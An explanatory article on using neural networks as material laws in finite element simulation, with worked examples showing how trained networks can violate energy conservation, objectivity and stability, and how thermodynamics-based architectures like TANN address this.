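# Neural networks as material laws in engineering simulation: physically inconsistent predictions, their consequences and their detection

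## Material laws in finite element analysis, and what a neural network replaces

Finite element analysis is a numerical method engineers use to compute how a solid body, such as a bridge girder or the ground beneath a foundation, deforms under load. The program divides the body into small, simply shaped elements that meet at points called nodes, and calculates how far each node moves. This calculation requires a rule that describes the material. Engineers have traditionally written that rule by hand, as equations with a few adjustable constants. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also trained neural networks to serve as this rule.

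A constitutive law, or material law, is the rule that gives a material's stress from its strain and, where it matters, from its loading history. Strain measures deformation relative to size, so a steel bar 1 m long that lengthens by 1 mm has a strain of 0.001. Stress is the internal force per unit area, so a bar with a cross-section of 1,000 mm² pulled with a force of 150 kN has a stress of 150 MPa. In three dimensions, stress and strain each have six independent components, three along the axes and three for shear.

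Fuhg, Padmanabha and colleagues (2024), in *A Review on Data-Driven Constitutive Laws for Solids*, sort the equations of solid mechanics into three sets: conservation principles, such as the balance of momentum; geometric relations between displacements and strains; and constitutive laws. The first two sets hold for every material, and only the constitutive law is empirical. Engineers need a constitutive law because, as Dornheim, Morand and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Networks for Constitutive Modeling*, the balance equations alone contain more unknowns than they can determine.

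### The finite element loop

Suppose that the steel has a Young's modulus E of 200 GPa, which means that each 0.001 of strain brings 200 MPa of stress, and that an engineer wants to know how far the bar stretches under 150 kN. The program starts from trial displacements of the nodes. From these it computes the strain at the integration points, the locations inside each element where it evaluates the constitutive law. The law turns each strain into a stress. The stresses, added up over the elements, amount to resisting forces at the nodes, and in equilibrium these forces balance the applied loads. Whatever imbalance remains is the residual, R(u), where u stands for all the nodal displacements together. If R is small enough, the program moves on to the next portion of load. Otherwise it solves

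K Δu = −R(u)

for a correction Δu and goes round again. This is the Newton-Raphson method, in the sequence of UBC's *Newton Raphson and Load Incrementation Slides* (2024), teaching material from the University of British Columbia. The matrix K is the stiffness of the structure at its present state, and the program assembles it from the tangent stiffness at each integration point, that is, the change of stress per small change of strain.

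For the bar, K is 200 kN per millimetre. At zero displacement the residual is the full 150 kN, so the correction is 0.75 mm. On the second pass, the strain of 0.00075 gives a stress of 150 MPa, which exactly balances the load. One correction is enough because the response is linear. A nonlinear response needs several, but an accurate tangent keeps the number low. For a smooth response, Abaqus' *Comparison of implicit and explicit time integration procedures* gives relative errors of 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ in successive iterations. A variant that keeps the initial stiffness throughout needs less computation per iteration but more iterations.

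Solvers that iterate in this way to reach equilibrium are implicit. Explicit solvers, which engineers use mostly for crashes, impacts and other fast events, instead divide the force imbalance at each node by the node's mass to get an acceleration. They use the acceleration to calculate the nodes' positions a very short time later, then evaluate the material law again. They use no tangent stiffness matrix for the structure, do not iterate and have no tolerance to meet.

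Explicit simulations need many small time steps. *Implementation of Hyperelastic Physics-Augmented Neural Networks in the Explicit Finite Element Codes* (Maurer, Eisenträger and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate of the longest admissible step as h/c, where h is the length of the smallest relevant element and c is the speed of a pressure wave in the material. In steel c is close to 6 km/s, so an element 6 mm long allows a step of about one microsecond. An explicit simulation typically takes between 10,000 and 1,000,000 increments, according to Abaqus' *Overview of Explicit Dynamics*, and most of the computing time is spent on element calculations, including the material law. A slow material law is therefore a serious problem. The law's stiffness still matters too, because it determines the wave speed and therefore the largest safe step.

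### A steel bar beyond its yield point

So far the bar has behaved like a spring, but steel does so only up to a limit, called the yield stress. We assume that this bar yields at 200 MPa, at a strain of 0.001, and that the stress then stays at 200 MPa however far the bar stretches. Real steels usually harden somewhat after yielding, but the simpler case is enough here.

When the bar is pulled to a strain of 0.003, the stress is 200 MPa, which accounts for only 0.001 of elastic strain, the part that springs back. The other 0.002 is plastic strain, which is permanent. When the load comes off, the stress falls along a line with the original slope and reaches zero at a strain of 0.002, so the bar ends up 2 mm longer than it began.

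On the way down the bar passes through a strain of 0.0025 at a stress of 100 MPa. On the way up it passed through the same strain at 200 MPa. No function of strain alone can give both answers, and this is why a constitutive law for steel, soil or concrete has to carry some record of the past. Hand-made laws do it with internal variables, quantities that record what the loading history has done to the material. The bar needs just one, the plastic strain εᵖ, and its law reads

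σ = E (ε − εᵖ), with σ never outside ±200 MPa.

A program applies this law in increments. It first assumes that the new strain is wholly elastic and computes a trial stress. If the strain rises from 0.001 to 0.003 in one increment, the trial stress is 600 MPa. This is 400 MPa more than the law allows, so the program reduces the stress to 200 MPa and adds 400 MPa / 200 GPa = 0.002 to the plastic strain. Two increments of half the size give the same result.

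The tangent stiffness also changes, from 200 GPa in the elastic range to zero during yielding. If the engineer applies 250 kN, the loop cannot find equilibrium, because the bar resists with at most 200 kN at any displacement and the equation for Δu has no solution. A failure to converge may therefore correctly indicate that the structure collapses, rather than a fault in the material law.

### The two laws of thermodynamics for a material

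Energy must also be conserved. Stretching the bar by 3 mm takes 500 J of work. Unloading it returns 100 J, and the bar loses the other 400 J irreversibly, mainly as heat.

The general form of this bookkeeping uses the free energy ψ, the recoverable energy stored per unit volume at constant temperature, and the dissipation D, the rate at which mechanical energy is irreversibly lost. Masi, Stefanou and colleagues (2020), in *Thermodynamics-based Artificial Neural Networks for constitutive modeling*, derive it for materials whose response does not depend on the speed of loading. Energy conservation requires that the power put into the material equal the rate of storage plus the rate of loss:

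σ · ε̇ = ψ̇ + D,

where the dot over a symbol means a rate of change. Now let ψ depend on the strain ε and on internal variables ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on, expand ψ̇ by the chain rule, and collect the terms that multiply the strain rate. The surroundings can impose any strain rate they like, and the balance has to hold for all of them, so the bracket in front of ε̇ must vanish. This leaves

σ = ∂ψ/∂ε and D = −Σ (∂ψ/∂ζᵢ) ζ̇ᵢ.

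Stress is the derivative of the free energy with respect to strain. The second law of thermodynamics then adds that D is never negative.

For the bar, ψ = ½E(ε − εᵖ)². Its derivative with respect to strain is the stress given above, and the dissipation D is σ times the rate of plastic strain. In tension the stress is positive and the plastic strain grows, so D is positive. If a law made the plastic strain shrink while the bar was still in tension, D would be negative and the bar would release energy that nobody had put in. A constitutive law is thermodynamically consistent if it conserves energy and keeps D at zero or above on every loading path, including untested ones.

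### What the network takes over

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. When a network is used as a constitutive law, it replaces only the step in the loop that computes stress from strain, while the equilibrium check and the correction of displacements stay the same.

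The simplest version, which Masi and colleagues call a black box, takes the current strain and the next strain increment as inputs and outputs the stress increment. A common refinement adds the current stress to the inputs, which gives the network some information about the past. In other designs, the network supplies only part of the law. Maurer and colleagues, for instance, model rubber with a network whose only output is the stored energy, and differentiate that energy to obtain the stress.

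The training examples come mainly from laboratory tests and simulations. In the laboratory, stress is difficult to obtain. Fuhg and colleagues note that engineers can measure strain almost directly but can only calculate stress from measured forces, and only where the loading is as simple as a straight pull. A standard test also yields only one loading path per specimen. The alternative is to simulate a small block of the material with its grains, fibres or voids, called a representative volume element, and record its average stress under any chosen strains. Mozaffar, Bostanabad and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts path-dependent plasticity*, did this for an aluminium alloy with rubber inclusions. They ran 15,000 random loading paths of 100 steps each, which took two weeks on 48 processor cores. Such data are plentiful and free of measurement noise, but they are only as good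 as the material laws that the simulation assumes for the aluminium and the rubber.

Commercial finite element programs accept new material laws through a user material subroutine. In Abaqus, a widely used program, the implicit solver calls UMAT for each material point at each iteration of every increment. It passes in the stress and internal variables at the start of the increment, along with the strain increment and the time increment. UMAT must return the new stress, the new internal variables and the tangent stiffness, which is a 6 × 6 matrix for six strain components. VUMAT, the counterpart for the explicit solver, does not return a tangent stiffness.

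According to the Abaqus reference page for UMAT, an incorrect tangent affects how fast the analysis converges but not its results, if it obtains any. The routine can also report stored energy and dissipation, but the program uses these values only for its energy output, not in the solution. The interface therefore does not screen out laws that create energy. The same page recommends testing any user-written law extensively, beginning with a single element. Single-element tests are a first step of verification (checking that the code solves its equations correctly), but they give little evidence of whether the law suits the material.

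Putting a trained network into a solver mostly means translating it, since researchers train networks in Python libraries while solvers take compiled Fortran or C. Maurer and colleagues wrote a script that generates a Fortran routine containing the trained weights and the derivative formulas. Their network has only two inputs, five hidden units and about 20 trained parameters. *A Gaussian Process State Space Formulation for Materials Constitutive Modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach for quasi-brittle materials, which crack as concrete does. Its law combines a network with a statistical interpolation method, and a VUMAT routine evaluates it from a file of 10,994 parameters.

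### Why engineers want learned laws

For an ordinary metal under ordinary loads, the hand-made law is hard to improve on. Mozaffar and colleagues themselves note that the classical von Mises model needs only a single tension test to characterise a metal's plastic behaviour. Maurer and colleagues fitted their network and a hand-made law with three constants to the same classic rubber data, and the hand-made law fitted slightly better (a mean squared error of 0.0042 MPa², against 0.0051 MPa² for the network). In a simulated impact of a steel ball on a rubber figure, the two gave similar results in comparable computing time.

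Neural networks are attractive for materials that are hard to describe with a conventional law. *Neural Network-Based Material Modeling* (Wu and Ghaboussi, 1995) describes how engineers have made material laws since Hooke. They test the material, postulate a mathematical model, compare its predictions with further tests, and modify it to cover whatever it failed to explain. For reinforced concrete, each round adds parameters, because the concrete cracks and softens, the steel yields, and the two act on each other. Sands, masonry and fibre composites are similarly difficult because their behaviour depends on how their grains, bricks or fibres are arranged. With a neural network, engineers don't have to postulate the form of the law, and the predictions are sometimes more accurate. Dornheim and colleagues report a comparison on hot compression tests of a high-strength steel in which the mean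 percentage error was 7.62 for a conventional law and 2.58 for a network, though they add that this error measure penalises over- and underprediction unequally and is a poor basis for comparing models.

The other reason is computing time. If a simulated block of microstructure can supply the stress, one could in principle run such a simulation at every integration point of the structure instead of using a constitutive law for the composite. This multiscale method is called FE², and Dornheim and colleagues judge it usually too slow for engineering use. Mozaffar and colleagues needed two weeks on 48 cores to simulate 15,000 paths, or roughly one core-hour per path. At that rate, a modest structural model with 100,000 integration points would need some 100,000 core-hours for a single loading history, even before the solver repeats any step in search of equilibrium. A network trained on such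 simulations replaces each one with a few matrix multiplications. This is probably the strongest practical argument for learned laws, but it applies only where the alternative is slow to compute, which was not the case for the rubber figure.

### From concrete in 1991 to recurrent networks

Ghaboussi, Garrett and Wu introduced the idea in *Knowledge-Based Modeling of Material Behavior with Neural Networks* (1991), where they trained a network on published tests of plain concrete. For concrete loaded steadily in two directions, the network predicted the two stress increments from the two stresses, the two strains and the two strain increments. A second version predicted strain from stress, but only the first fits directly into the finite element loop. For repeated compression, they added two earlier points of the stress-strain curve to the inputs as a short memory. Dornheim and colleagues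 report that the networks gave adequate predictions for steady loading paths absent from their training data, but not for an unseen cycle at low stress.

Wu's doctoral work of the same year, which the 1995 report reproduces, extended the method to reinforced concrete panels, using 14 for training and 10 for testing. Wu also noted that the network gave stress increments but no tangent stiffness, so it could be used directly in an explicit solver but not in an implicit one of the Newton-Raphson type. Wu and Ghaboussi proposed ways to train the network to provide the missing stiffness matrix, but left testing in a finite element program to later work.

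Memory was the harder problem. In 1998 Ghaboussi and colleagues built a network for sand that took in progressively more past points, but the number of weights grew with every point, which limited the method to short histories. Recurrent networks avoid this growth by passing a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Training determines what these numbers record. *A data-driven reduced-order surrogate model for entire elastoplastic simulations* (2023) compares their role to that of the plastic variables in a hand-made law. By 2019 Mozaffar and colleagues had a recurrent network with about three million weights that closely reproduced the changing yield limit of their aluminium and rubber composite on loading paths that were not in its training data. More recent work, such as *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* (2026),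 uses newer architectures for plasticity and damage.

Unlike a plastic strain, the hidden state has no assigned physical meaning, and no equation ties it to a free energy or to a dissipation. In 2020, Masi and colleagues objected to black-box networks in general because nothing guarantees that their predictions obey the first and second laws of thermodynamics, especially on data not used in training.

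## How a trained network comes to predict impossible material behaviour

A network can match every stress in its training data and still describe a material that could not exist. Training compares predicted stresses with known ones, but most physical laws concern other things, such as the energy put in and recovered over a loading cycle, or whether rotating the whole body changes the predicted material response.

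### What the training error leaves free

Training usually minimises the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σ |σ̂(εᵢ) − σᵢ|²,

where εᵢ and σᵢ are N known pairs of strain and stress and σ̂ is the network's prediction. Only stress values at the sampled strains enter L. The slope of the predicted curve, which an implicit solver needs as the tangent stiffness, does not enter it, and neither does the work done around a cycle.

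For the steel bar, a network can match every sampled stress and still predict a negative stiffness. Suppose that in the elastic range it predicts the true stress plus a sinusoidal ripple with an amplitude of 1 MPa that repeats every 0.00003 of strain. If the samples also lie 0.00003 apart, at points where the ripple is zero, L is exactly zero. Between the samples, the predicted stress is wrong by at most 1 MPa, or 0.5% of the yield stress. But the slope of the ripple reaches 2π × 1 MPa / 0.00003, or about 209 GPa, so the predicted stiffness varies between −9 and 409 GPa, when the true value is 200 GPa.

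Trained networks seldom ripple this fast. *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* notes that the usual nonlinear functions inside a network tend to produce smooth, slowly varying curves. This generally keeps the slopes reasonable, though it sets no limit on them, and it makes the sharp corner where a metal starts to yield harder to reproduce. Researchers can also include slopes in the training error, a technique called Sobolev training, but this requires slope data, which a laboratory test supplies only along the path it follows.

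The theoretical case for neural networks rests on the universal approximation theorem. As Dornheim and colleagues put it, a feedforward network with enough parameters can represent any continuous functional relation. A network close to the true material law therefore exists, but Fuhg and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee convergence with finite computing resources. Even a network close to the true law can break physical laws, because countless physically inconsistent stress functions lie within 1% of any consistent one. Neither the theorem nor the training error gives any reason to prefer the consistent function.

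### Energy from a closed loading cycle

Consider a flat elastic sheet that an engineer can stretch in two perpendicular directions. Its true law, with stiffnesses in GPa, is

σ₁ = 100 ε₁ + 30 ε₂ and σ₂ = 30 ε₁ + 100 ε₂.

The two values of 30 are the cross-stiffnesses, which give the stress in one direction due to strain in the other. Now suppose that a trained network has settled on

σ₁ = 100 ε₁ + 32 ε₂ and σ₂ = 28 ε₁ + 100 ε₂.

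At ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.001, the true stresses are both 130 MPa, and the network predicts 132 and 128 MPa. The error in each is about 1.5%, which would be considered a good fit in most material testing.

The sheet follows a square path in strain if it is stretched in direction 1, then in direction 2, and then released in direction 1, then in direction 2. Only one strain changes on each leg, so the work per unit volume is the average stress in that direction times the change in strain. On the first leg, σ₁ rises from 0 to 100 MPa, so the work is 50 MPa × 0.001 = 50 kJ per cubic metre. On the second, σ₂ starts at 28 MPa because the sheet is already stretched in direction 1, and rises to 128 MPa, which takes 78 kJ. On the third, σ₁ falls from 132 to 32 MPa and the sheet returns 82 kJ. On the last, σ₂ falls from 100 MPa to zero and the sheet returns 50 kJ.

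| Leg, as (ε₁, ε₂) | Work put in, true law (kJ/m³) | Work put in, fitted law (kJ/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.001, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| (0.001, 0) to (0.001, 0.001) | 80 | 78 |
| (0.001, 0.001) to (0, 0.001) | −80 | −82 |
| (0, 0.001) to (0, 0) | −50 | −50 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | −4 |

With the fitted law, the sheet returns to its original shape, free of stress, and has released 4 kJ per cubic metre, about 3% of the 130 kJ that the true material stores at the far corner of the square. Nothing in the sheet has been used up, so every further cycle releases another 4 kJ.

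In the opposite direction, the sheet takes in 50 and 82 kJ on two legs and returns 78 and 50 kJ on the other two, so it absorbs 4 kJ. Stress in an elastic law depends only on the current strain, so any cycle can be run in reverse, and if the net work around it is not zero, the law creates energy in one of the two directions. Someone who ran the cycle only in the direction that absorbs energy could mistake the loss for ordinary internal friction.

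The result does not depend on the square. For any closed path, Green's theorem turns the work into an integral over the enclosed area:

W = ∬ (∂σ₂/∂ε₁ − ∂σ₁/∂ε₂) dε₁ dε₂.

In this example, this is (28 − 32) GPa × 0.001², or −4 kJ per cubic metre. An elastic law therefore conserves energy on every cycle only if the two cross-stiffnesses agree at every strain. They agree automatically when both stresses are derivatives of one free energy ψ, since each cross-stiffness then equals ∂²ψ/∂ε₁∂ε₂. In three dimensions, six stresses and six strains make 15 such pairs. A network with a separate output for each stress does not enforce this agreement. The problem is bigger for large deformations. *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery* (2022) describes the common approach as learning nine stress components as nine generic functions of nine deformation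 components.

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose every training test stretches the sheet equally in both directions. The law σ₁ = 98 ε₁ + 32 ε₂, σ₂ = 28 ε₁ + 102 ε₂ then fits every test perfectly, because both stresses equal 130 GPa times the common strain. Yet it still gives out 4 kJ on the square cycle. This matters in practice because, as Dornheim and colleagues observe, laboratory loading paths are nearly proportional. The strain components grow in an almost fixed ratio, so the paths enclose almost no area.

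### Negative dissipation in a material that yields

Once a material yields, it can absorb energy over a closed cycle without breaking the second law, as the steel bar did. Only negative dissipation breaks that law, and engineers cannot calculate dissipation from a black-box network, so a violation can go unnoticed when the stress curve looks plausible.

A network can predict that a material returns more work than it receives if it gets the slopes of the stress–strain curve wrong. Suppose a material carries a stress σ. A small strain step Δε raises the stress with slope k₁, and the return step lowers it with slope k₂. The first step takes σΔε + ½k₁Δε² of work per unit volume, the second returns (σ + k₁Δε)Δε − ½k₂Δε², and the material keeps the difference, ½(k₂ − k₁)Δε². This difference is negative if the network predicts a k₂ smaller than k₁. When a bar with an elastic modulus of 200 GPa yields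 at constant stress, k₁ is zero and k₂ is 200 GPa, so only a large error would make k₂ smaller than k₁. In the elastic range the two slopes should be equal, so even a slight error can make the difference negative.

A network that takes the strain increment as an input learns loading and unloading from different examples, and may give them slightly different slopes. Suppose it predicts 202 GPa for loading and 198 GPa for unloading, each within 1% of the true value. If a bar under a tension of 100 MPa is stretched by a further strain of 0.0001 and then returned to its starting strain, it releases a net 20 J per cubic metre. The stress ends at 100.4 MPa, so the bar also holds more elastic energy than before. The elastic range is the easiest part of the curve to fit, but it is also where the smallest error is enough to violate thermodynamics.

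*Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* derives a condition that can be checked from stresses and strains alone. If the material starts undamaged with no stored energy, and its free energy can never be negative, then the total work done on it since the start (stored energy plus dissipation) can never be negative. Penalising violations of this condition during training did not significantly change the predictions. This may be partly because the condition is weak. Once the steel bar has dissipated 400 kJ per cubic metre, a faulty law could return 300 kJ of it and the total work would still be positive.

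Training data that obey the second law help a network obey it too. Masi and colleagues built energy conservation into the structure of their network but let it learn the sign of the dissipation from the data, and the dissipation it predicted stayed positive. They tested only some loading paths, so this result does not guarantee positive dissipation on others.

### Rotated observers and rotated specimens

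If an engineer turns a loaded bar together with its grips, the stress turns with the bar and is otherwise unchanged. A material law must reproduce this behaviour, a requirement called objectivity. The requirement is easy to break when displacements are large, because a common measure of deformation, the deformation gradient F, includes rotation as well as stretch. For an undeformed bar in its original position, F is the identity matrix. Turning the bar through 5° without stretching it reduces the first entry from 1 to 0.9962 and changes two off-diagonal entries from 0 to ±0.0872. A law that treated the change in the first entry as a strain would predict a compressive stress of about 760 MPa in unloaded steel. A network trained on F has to learn from examples that all rotation matrices mean no deformation, but its training data can include only some of them.

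The choice of inputs can remove this problem completely. For any rotation Q, the product C = FᵀF is the same for QF as for F, since QᵀQ is the identity. Fuhg and colleagues state that laws relating C to a matching stress measure are automatically objective, while laws relating F directly to stress need extra enforcement. They also describe a recurrent network for a porous, fluid-filled material with damage, whose design did not guarantee objectivity. Its developers re-expressed the training data in a spectral form, which reduced the differences in stress and energy between observers.

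Material symmetry concerns the specimen alone. An isotropic material responds the same way whichever direction the laboratory cuts the specimen in. The fitted sheet also fails this test, because the side stress is 28 GPa times the strain when the strain is in direction 1 and 32 GPa times the strain when it is in direction 2. This fault is separate from the failure to conserve energy. If the cross-stiffnesses were both 30 GPa and the direct stiffnesses were 100 and 103 GPa, the sheet would conserve energy exactly but still respond differently after a quarter turn.

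A trained network can make symmetry errors even on its training data. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) compares four networks on data from an isotropic reference model. For an element from the training set whose out-of-plane shear stresses should be zero, only one of the four predicted zero. One remedy is to add rotated copies of the data, as Lefik and Schrefler did for the cross-section of superconducting fibres, according to Dornheim and colleagues. The network then learns the symmetry from examples, so it reproduces the symmetry only as well as it fits the copies.

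### Stress without strain

A network's output at zero strain depends on its weights and is rarely zero. An unloaded part would then contain stress, and the solver would deform it until the stress was gone. The obvious repair is to subtract the unwanted value. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (2026), in which the network supplies the stored energy of a rubber-like material, subtracts the energy at rest and a pressure term proportional to the change of volume.

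Such corrections can introduce new errors. *Consistent machine learning for topology optimization with microstructure-dependent neural network material models* (2024) reports that one published form of the stress correction violates both material symmetry and polyconvexity, a condition on the stored energy that supports stability at large strain. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in fibrous materials a pressure cannot cancel a leftover stress along the fibres, because it acts equally in all directions.

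Networks that predict stress increments have a related fault, whose effect builds up over time. When the strain does not change, the stress in a rate-independent material should not change either, but the network may still predict a small increment. If that increment is 0.001 MPa and keeps its sign over 100,000 increments, a modest number for an explicit simulation, the error in a part that has not moved reaches 100 MPa, half the yield stress of the steel bar.

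One remedy is to add artificial training examples that pair a zero strain increment with a zero stress increment at many different stresses and strains. These examples require no tests, because the answer is already known. They push the output towards zero at the chosen states but leave a small error elsewhere. Lefik and Schrefler (2003), in *Artificial neural network as an incremental non-linear constitutive model*, reported difficulties with the incremental form and proposed two solutions. Their network was very sensitive to the size of the strain increment. *A physics-informed deep neural network for surrogate modeling in classical elasto-plasticity* (2022) reports that Lefik and Schrefler added auxiliary training data, which improved the results but left some unacceptable.

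Changing the network's structure removes the offset exactly. *Learning Constitutive Relations using Symmetric Positive Definite Neural Networks* (2020) has the network output a triangular matrix L instead of the stress, and calculates the stress increment as LLᵀΔε, where Δε is the strain increment. The stress increment is therefore zero whenever Δε is zero, whatever the network's weights.

### Beyond the training range

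A smooth network's predictions between two nearby training samples cannot differ much from its predictions at those samples, but this constraint disappears outside the data. Dornheim and colleagues explain that nothing in the training of purely data-driven models encourages them to extrapolate, and that they typically become highly nonlinear beyond the training region. The prediction there depends more on the network's construction than on the material. If the network's activation functions level off for large inputs, as the classic S-shaped ones do, the predicted stress eventually becomes constant and the tangent stiffness falls to zero, even for a rubber that stiffens as it stretches.

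Engineers can use a network outside its training range without noticing. Laboratories try to deform specimens uniformly, but real components have holes, corners and welds. Dornheim and colleagues note that the stresses and strain paths in these components often fall outside the experimental range. An incremental network's own errors can also push its inputs out of range. Each predicted stress becomes an input for the next step, so an early error shifts all later inputs, even on a strain path that resembles the training paths. Fuhg and colleagues judge that networks relying on past stresses and strains in this way will probably fail on long and complex loading histories.

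A fitted material model can fail only slightly outside the range of its data. In *A physics-informed evolutionary regression framework for constitutive models of soils*, Foroughi Boroujeni, Faramarzi and colleagues modelled sand using triaxial tests, which squeeze a cylinder of soil along its axis under a constant surrounding pressure. They fitted a polynomial to tests at 50, 200 and 400 kPa and checked it on tests at 100 and 300 kPa, with a coefficient of determination of 99% for both sets. At 500 kPa, the predicted stress curve diverged from the measured one after 5% axial strain. The polynomial had only five terms, and a network has far more freedom to produce such errors. The researchers attribute the error to the lack of a thermodynamic constraint, but a curve that departs from a measurement does not by itself break any physical law.

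Some extrapolations are physically impossible. *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws* (2026) considers a piece of material whose volume shrinks towards zero. Without a special growth term in the learned energy, the stress stays finite, so a finite load could squeeze the material to a point. The term makes the compressive stress grow without limit. A simulation can approach this state by accident if a poor trial displacement early in a Newton-Raphson iteration crushes an element almost flat, although no test comes near it and no engineer would simulate it on purpose.

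### Faulty data and faulty code

The data so far have been correct but incomplete. Real measurements also contain noise and vary between specimens of the same material. A laboratory might measure the two cross-stiffnesses of the sheet on two specimens and obtain 32 and 28 GPa, both within 7% of the true value. A network that reproduces both measurements exactly has learned the energy-producing law of the square cycle, and in this case a closer fit makes the violation worse.

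Errors can also come from measuring how a material deforms. Han, Pundir and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Physics-Consistent Material Behavior from Dynamic Displacements*, train a network on the recorded motion of a body, without any stress data. They say a law learned this way may break physical constraints because the displacements are noisy and because recording them only at separate points introduces error. They also warn that earlier laws learned from motion alone can look realistic and still violate such constraints.

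Data may also come from behaviour that the chosen type of law cannot represent. One data set used by Tacke and colleagues comes from specimens of ten human brains, loaded and unloaded in tension, compression and shear. Brain tissue loses energy in each cycle, so its loading and unloading curves differ. The experimenters took the mean of the two curves as the elastic response, with 17 points for each type of loading. An elastic network trained on these points therefore has to fit an average curve that the tissue followed in neither loading nor unloading.

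A network designed to satisfy physical laws can still violate them because of a programming mistake. Tacke and colleagues had large language models write the code for networks meant to satisfy nine conditions by construction, including energy conservation, objectivity, material symmetry and zero stress at rest. They then checked each network numerically. Of the networks written by Claude Opus 4.7, 90% passed every check, compared with 47% of those written by Kimi K2.5. Adding a second language model to inspect the code and send back faulty versions raised these shares to 95% and 60%. The checks sample a finite number of deformations, so some of the networks that passed may still contain errors.

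### Unlawful, unstable or inaccurate

Calling every bad prediction unphysical groups together faults that have different remedies. The fitted sheet is accurate to 1.5% and stable, meaning that it resists any further strain, but it is unlawful because it creates energy. The rippled steel bar is lawful but unstable wherever the slope of its stress curve is negative. It conserves energy exactly because, with only one strain component, any stress curve has a free energy equal to the area under it. A sheet with both cross-stiffnesses at 40 GPa is lawful and stable but inaccurate, with an error of 7.7% at the far corner of the square.

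An unlawful response is wrong for every material, and no measurement could justify it. Instability is different because some materials really are unstable. Concrete stretched beyond its peak stress softens: it cracks, and the stress falls while the strain goes on rising. A simple law for this is σ = (1 − d)Eε, where the internal variable d measures damage and grows from 0 to 1. Its free energy is ½(1 − d)Eε², and the dissipation works out as

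D = ½Eε²ḋ.

As long as damage only grows, D is never negative, however steeply the stress falls. A softening law can therefore be consistent with thermodynamics, even though it may cause serious difficulties in the solver.

Papers often list stability with the physical laws. Han and colleagues name it beside objectivity and zero stress at rest, and Tacke and colleagues include polyconvexity among their nine conditions. This is reasonable for the elastic materials in these two papers. Polyconvexity is stricter than stability. It implies ellipticity, a weaker condition that rules out a sudden concentration of strain in a thin band, but an energy can satisfy ellipticity without being polyconvex. Tacke and colleagues ask for polyconvexity in the design but test only for ellipticity.

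Whether a falling stress curve is an error therefore depends on the material. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* cites reports of plain recurrent networks predicting stress that decreases with increasing strain, and describes this response as severely nonphysical. It would be nonphysical in a metal that hardens, but the same curve may be correct for cracking concrete, and a network that excludes it cannot describe that material. The formula LLᵀΔε has this limitation because the stress increment it gives never opposes the strain increment, which rules out softening along with the false instabilities.

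## The case for building thermodynamics into the network

Researchers who build thermodynamics into the network start from the premise that a network gains nothing from being able to represent a material law that creates energy. They argue that training covers only some loading paths, so it should not be relied on to enforce thermodynamic laws that must hold on every path. Masi and colleagues, who warned that inconsistent predictions can be "even dangerous for real applications", developed the idea in 2020 as the Thermodynamics-based Artificial Neural Network (TANN).

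The elastic sheet, with its measured cross-stiffnesses of 32 and 28 GPa, illustrates the effect of such a restriction. If the network outputs only the free energy and the program differentiates it to get the stresses, the energy's only cross term, c ε₁ε₂, gives both stresses the same cross-stiffness c. Training can no longer match both measurements, and the least-squares fit is c = 30 GPa. This equals the true value only because the two measurement errors cancel. The restricted law fits the data less closely, but it is a better law because it conserves energy whatever the measurement errors.

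Supporters also expect the restriction to reduce the amount of training data needed. Masi and colleagues reason that a network with the laws built in does not have to learn them from examples. In three dimensions its target is also easier to learn, because the free energy is still a single number while the stress has six components.

### From a strain increment to a stress

At constant temperature, TANN consists of two sub-networks; a third predicts temperature changes where they matter. The inputs are the current strain, stress and internal variables, and the next strain increment. In the steel bar example, the bar has just reached its yield stress of 200 MPa at a strain of 0.001, and the solver applies a further strain of 0.002. If the sub-networks are ideally trained, the calculation runs as follows.

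1. The program adds the increment to the strain, which becomes 0.003.
2. One sub-network predicts the change of the internal variable, here the plastic strain. The change is 0.002, and the program adds it to the old value of zero.
3. The other sub-network takes the new strain and the new plastic strain and outputs the free energy, 100 kJ per cubic metre.
4. The program differentiates this output with respect to strain and obtains the stress, 200 MPa.
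5. It also differentiates the output with respect to plastic strain, which gives −200 MPa. It reverses the sign and multiplies by the plastic strain increment. The result is the energy dissipated, 400 kJ per cubic metre.

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule through the layers of the network, and is exact up to rounding. Stress and dissipation are therefore consistent with the same energy function, and the balance σ · ε̇ = ψ̇ + D holds whatever that function is. A badly trained sub-network would give the wrong energy and the wrong stress, but the balance would still hold. Over finite increments a small discrepancy remains, because the program evaluates the derivatives only at the end of each increment.

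### Why common activation functions fail

ReLU, a popular choice for the nonlinear function inside each unit, returns zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. An energy function built from these units is piecewise linear, so its derivative, the stress, is piecewise constant, and the tangent stiffness is zero almost everywhere.

ReLU also prevents the network from learning its biases from stress errors. Suppose one hidden unit contributes v A(wε + b) to the energy, where A is the activation function and the weights v and w and the bias b are trainable. Its contribution to the stress is v w A′(wε + b). Training adjusts b using the derivative of this stress with respect to b, which is v w A″(wε + b). For ReLU, the second derivative A″ is zero wherever it is defined, so the stress error produces no change in b. Masi and colleagues call this the problem of second-order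 vanishing gradients.

In a simple test, a network with six hidden units had to learn the function x² and its slope 2x from 1,000 samples between −1 and 1. With ReLU units, the combined mean absolute error on new samples was 0.15. With units that return the square of a positive input, the error was 0.000006 after 148 passes through the data. ELU, a common smoother function that is exponential for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, reached 0.011 after 17,280 passes. The researchers acknowledge that quadratic units have an advantage in learning a quadratic function. The same advantage helps with many real materials, since their elastic energy is close to quadratic at small strains.

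### The comparison with a standard network

For their main test, Masi and colleagues generated data from a hand-made material law with the same stiffness and yield stress as the steel bar. They used three versions of the law: one that yields at constant stress, one that hardens and one that softens. For each version, they computed 2,000 random states with random strain increments. They used half of these for training, a quarter to decide when to stop training and a quarter for testing. A three-dimensional version with the von Mises law used 6,000 samples, some of which followed stretching in one or two directions.

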